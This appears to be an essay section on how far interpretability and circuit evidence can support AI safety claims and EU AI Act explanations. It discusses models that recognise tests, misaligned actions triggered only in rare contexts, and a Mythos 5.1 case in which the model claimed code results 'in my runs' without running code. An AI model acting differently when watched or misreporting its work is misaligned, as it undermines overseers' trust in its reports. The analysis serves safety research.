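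The same report explains that Anthropic doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them, so it also uses evidence about training, capabilities, earlier models and audits. The company ran most of its important evaluations both with and without steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations, in this case to suppress the model's representation that it was being tested. If the model behaves equally well with the vectors, its good behaviour is less likely to depend on recognising a test, and so more likely to carry over outside tests. But the vectors may not suppress every form of that recognition.

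Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview cited a "limited amount" of such work on recent models as further reassurance. It also described the rare-trigger problem, in which a misaligned action might occur only in unusual contexts, some of which might also be good opportunities to do harm. Anthropic expected such combinations to be rare but possible.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports more detailed work. Another Claude model reviewed transcripts with the tool that puts activations into words, and humans reviewed the patterns it found. In one case, Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new game-playing strategy won "in my runs" although it had no way to run code, and the tool's description of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This helps explain a known lapse. But the team chose transcripts that monitoring had already flagged,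 mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so the analysis can't show how the final model handles ordinary inputs.

None of this interpretability evidence includes a claim that deployment inputs use a circuit found on test inputs. All of it comes from one company, and other developers may work differently. It also goes out of date quickly, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after the 5.1 card, and a circuit found in one model may not exist in the next.

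### Circuits in frontier models

The best-known circuit work on a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from millions of features that are easier to interpret. They then drew attribution graphs, each showing how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs include error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and they treat the model's attention patterns as given.

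The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even for those prompts, the published findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A second route could therefore run through the error nodes, or through the computation that determines where the model attends, without appearing as a readable path.

Comparing graphs from different prompts is harder than reading one graph. Different prompts activate different features, and the researchers group related features by hand, so whether two graphs match depends partly on their judgement. Interpreting one graph takes hours, so it isn't practical to cover the hundreds of prompts that a useful sampling bound requires. Features may also recur too little across prompts, as they did in Li and Subramani's experiments on a much smaller model.

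Interventions can avoid some of these problems. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents "Texas" and then answers "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is a proper interchange test on an intermediate representation, and it supports the claim that the model handles questions about the two states in a similar way. But a handful of such swaps doesn't show how the model handles rare inputs.

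### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The question of circuit evidence arises in law under the EU AI Act. Mahale quotes three duties from the Act as amended by Regulation 2026/1744. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

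None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic through its design, inputs and training, without tracing attention heads. Circuit evidence might supplement that description and could in principle help someone interpret an output. But very few of the people overseeing a system would benefit from a statement that a decision depends mainly on early layers, which is the kind of statement Mahale's study generates for them.

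Article 86 comes closest to requiring a same-circuit claim. It concerns one person's case, while a circuit normally describes an average over test prompts. If a bank explains a refused loan with a circuit found on other applications, the explanation is true only if the model handled this application in the same way. Mahale designed a second set of statements for affected people, which begin with the part of the input that mattered most. Even the vaguest version differed in 39.5% of pairs of specifications. A bank could tell an applicant that one part of the application was decisive when an equally defensible analysis would have named another. The rate for a real lending model could be higher or lower.

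### Is the evidence too unstable to use?

Lan and colleagues argue that people responsible for medical or autonomous systems can't rely on interpretability findings while nobody can certify those findings. Mahale holds that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, and finds that current circuit evidence doesn't meet that standard.

If a regulator responded by prescribing part of the method, it could easily choose the wrong part, as Mahale's results show. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for under 1%. Yet fixing the ablation method lowered the flip rate by only three percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 14. Prescribing every choice would guarantee that auditors agreed, even if their answer was wrong.

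Mahale argues that people can measure how much weight the evidence deserves instead of assuming it, and that doing so takes few resources compared with the original sweep. On this view, a circuit deserves some weight if its description survives most reasonable analyses, and little otherwise. Anthropic's practice of combining many imperfect sources fits this approach, although Anthropic doesn't publish a comparable measure of stability for its interpretability findings.

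Combining evidence can let a weak argument survive for a long time if each new doubt seems small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that Anthropic now presents its alignment argument as a list of changes to an earlier one. Stronger capabilities had weakened some claims in the new version, but Anthropic judged that the conclusions still had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz mostly agrees for now, but worries that this format could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible.

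Stable results also don't help a safety argument if the analyses all make the same mistake. A track record would be a more direct measure. Before testing a model's behaviour on a new group of inputs, researchers would record whether they think the model uses the old circuit for that group, and then check whether the behaviour carried over. If it carried over in all of 60 independently chosen groups that they had judged to use the same circuit, they could say with 95% confidence that such verdicts mislead less than 5% of the time for groups of that kind. That would justify giving the verdicts some weight alongside other evidence, but the track record would not include any trigger too rare to appear in the behavioural tests.
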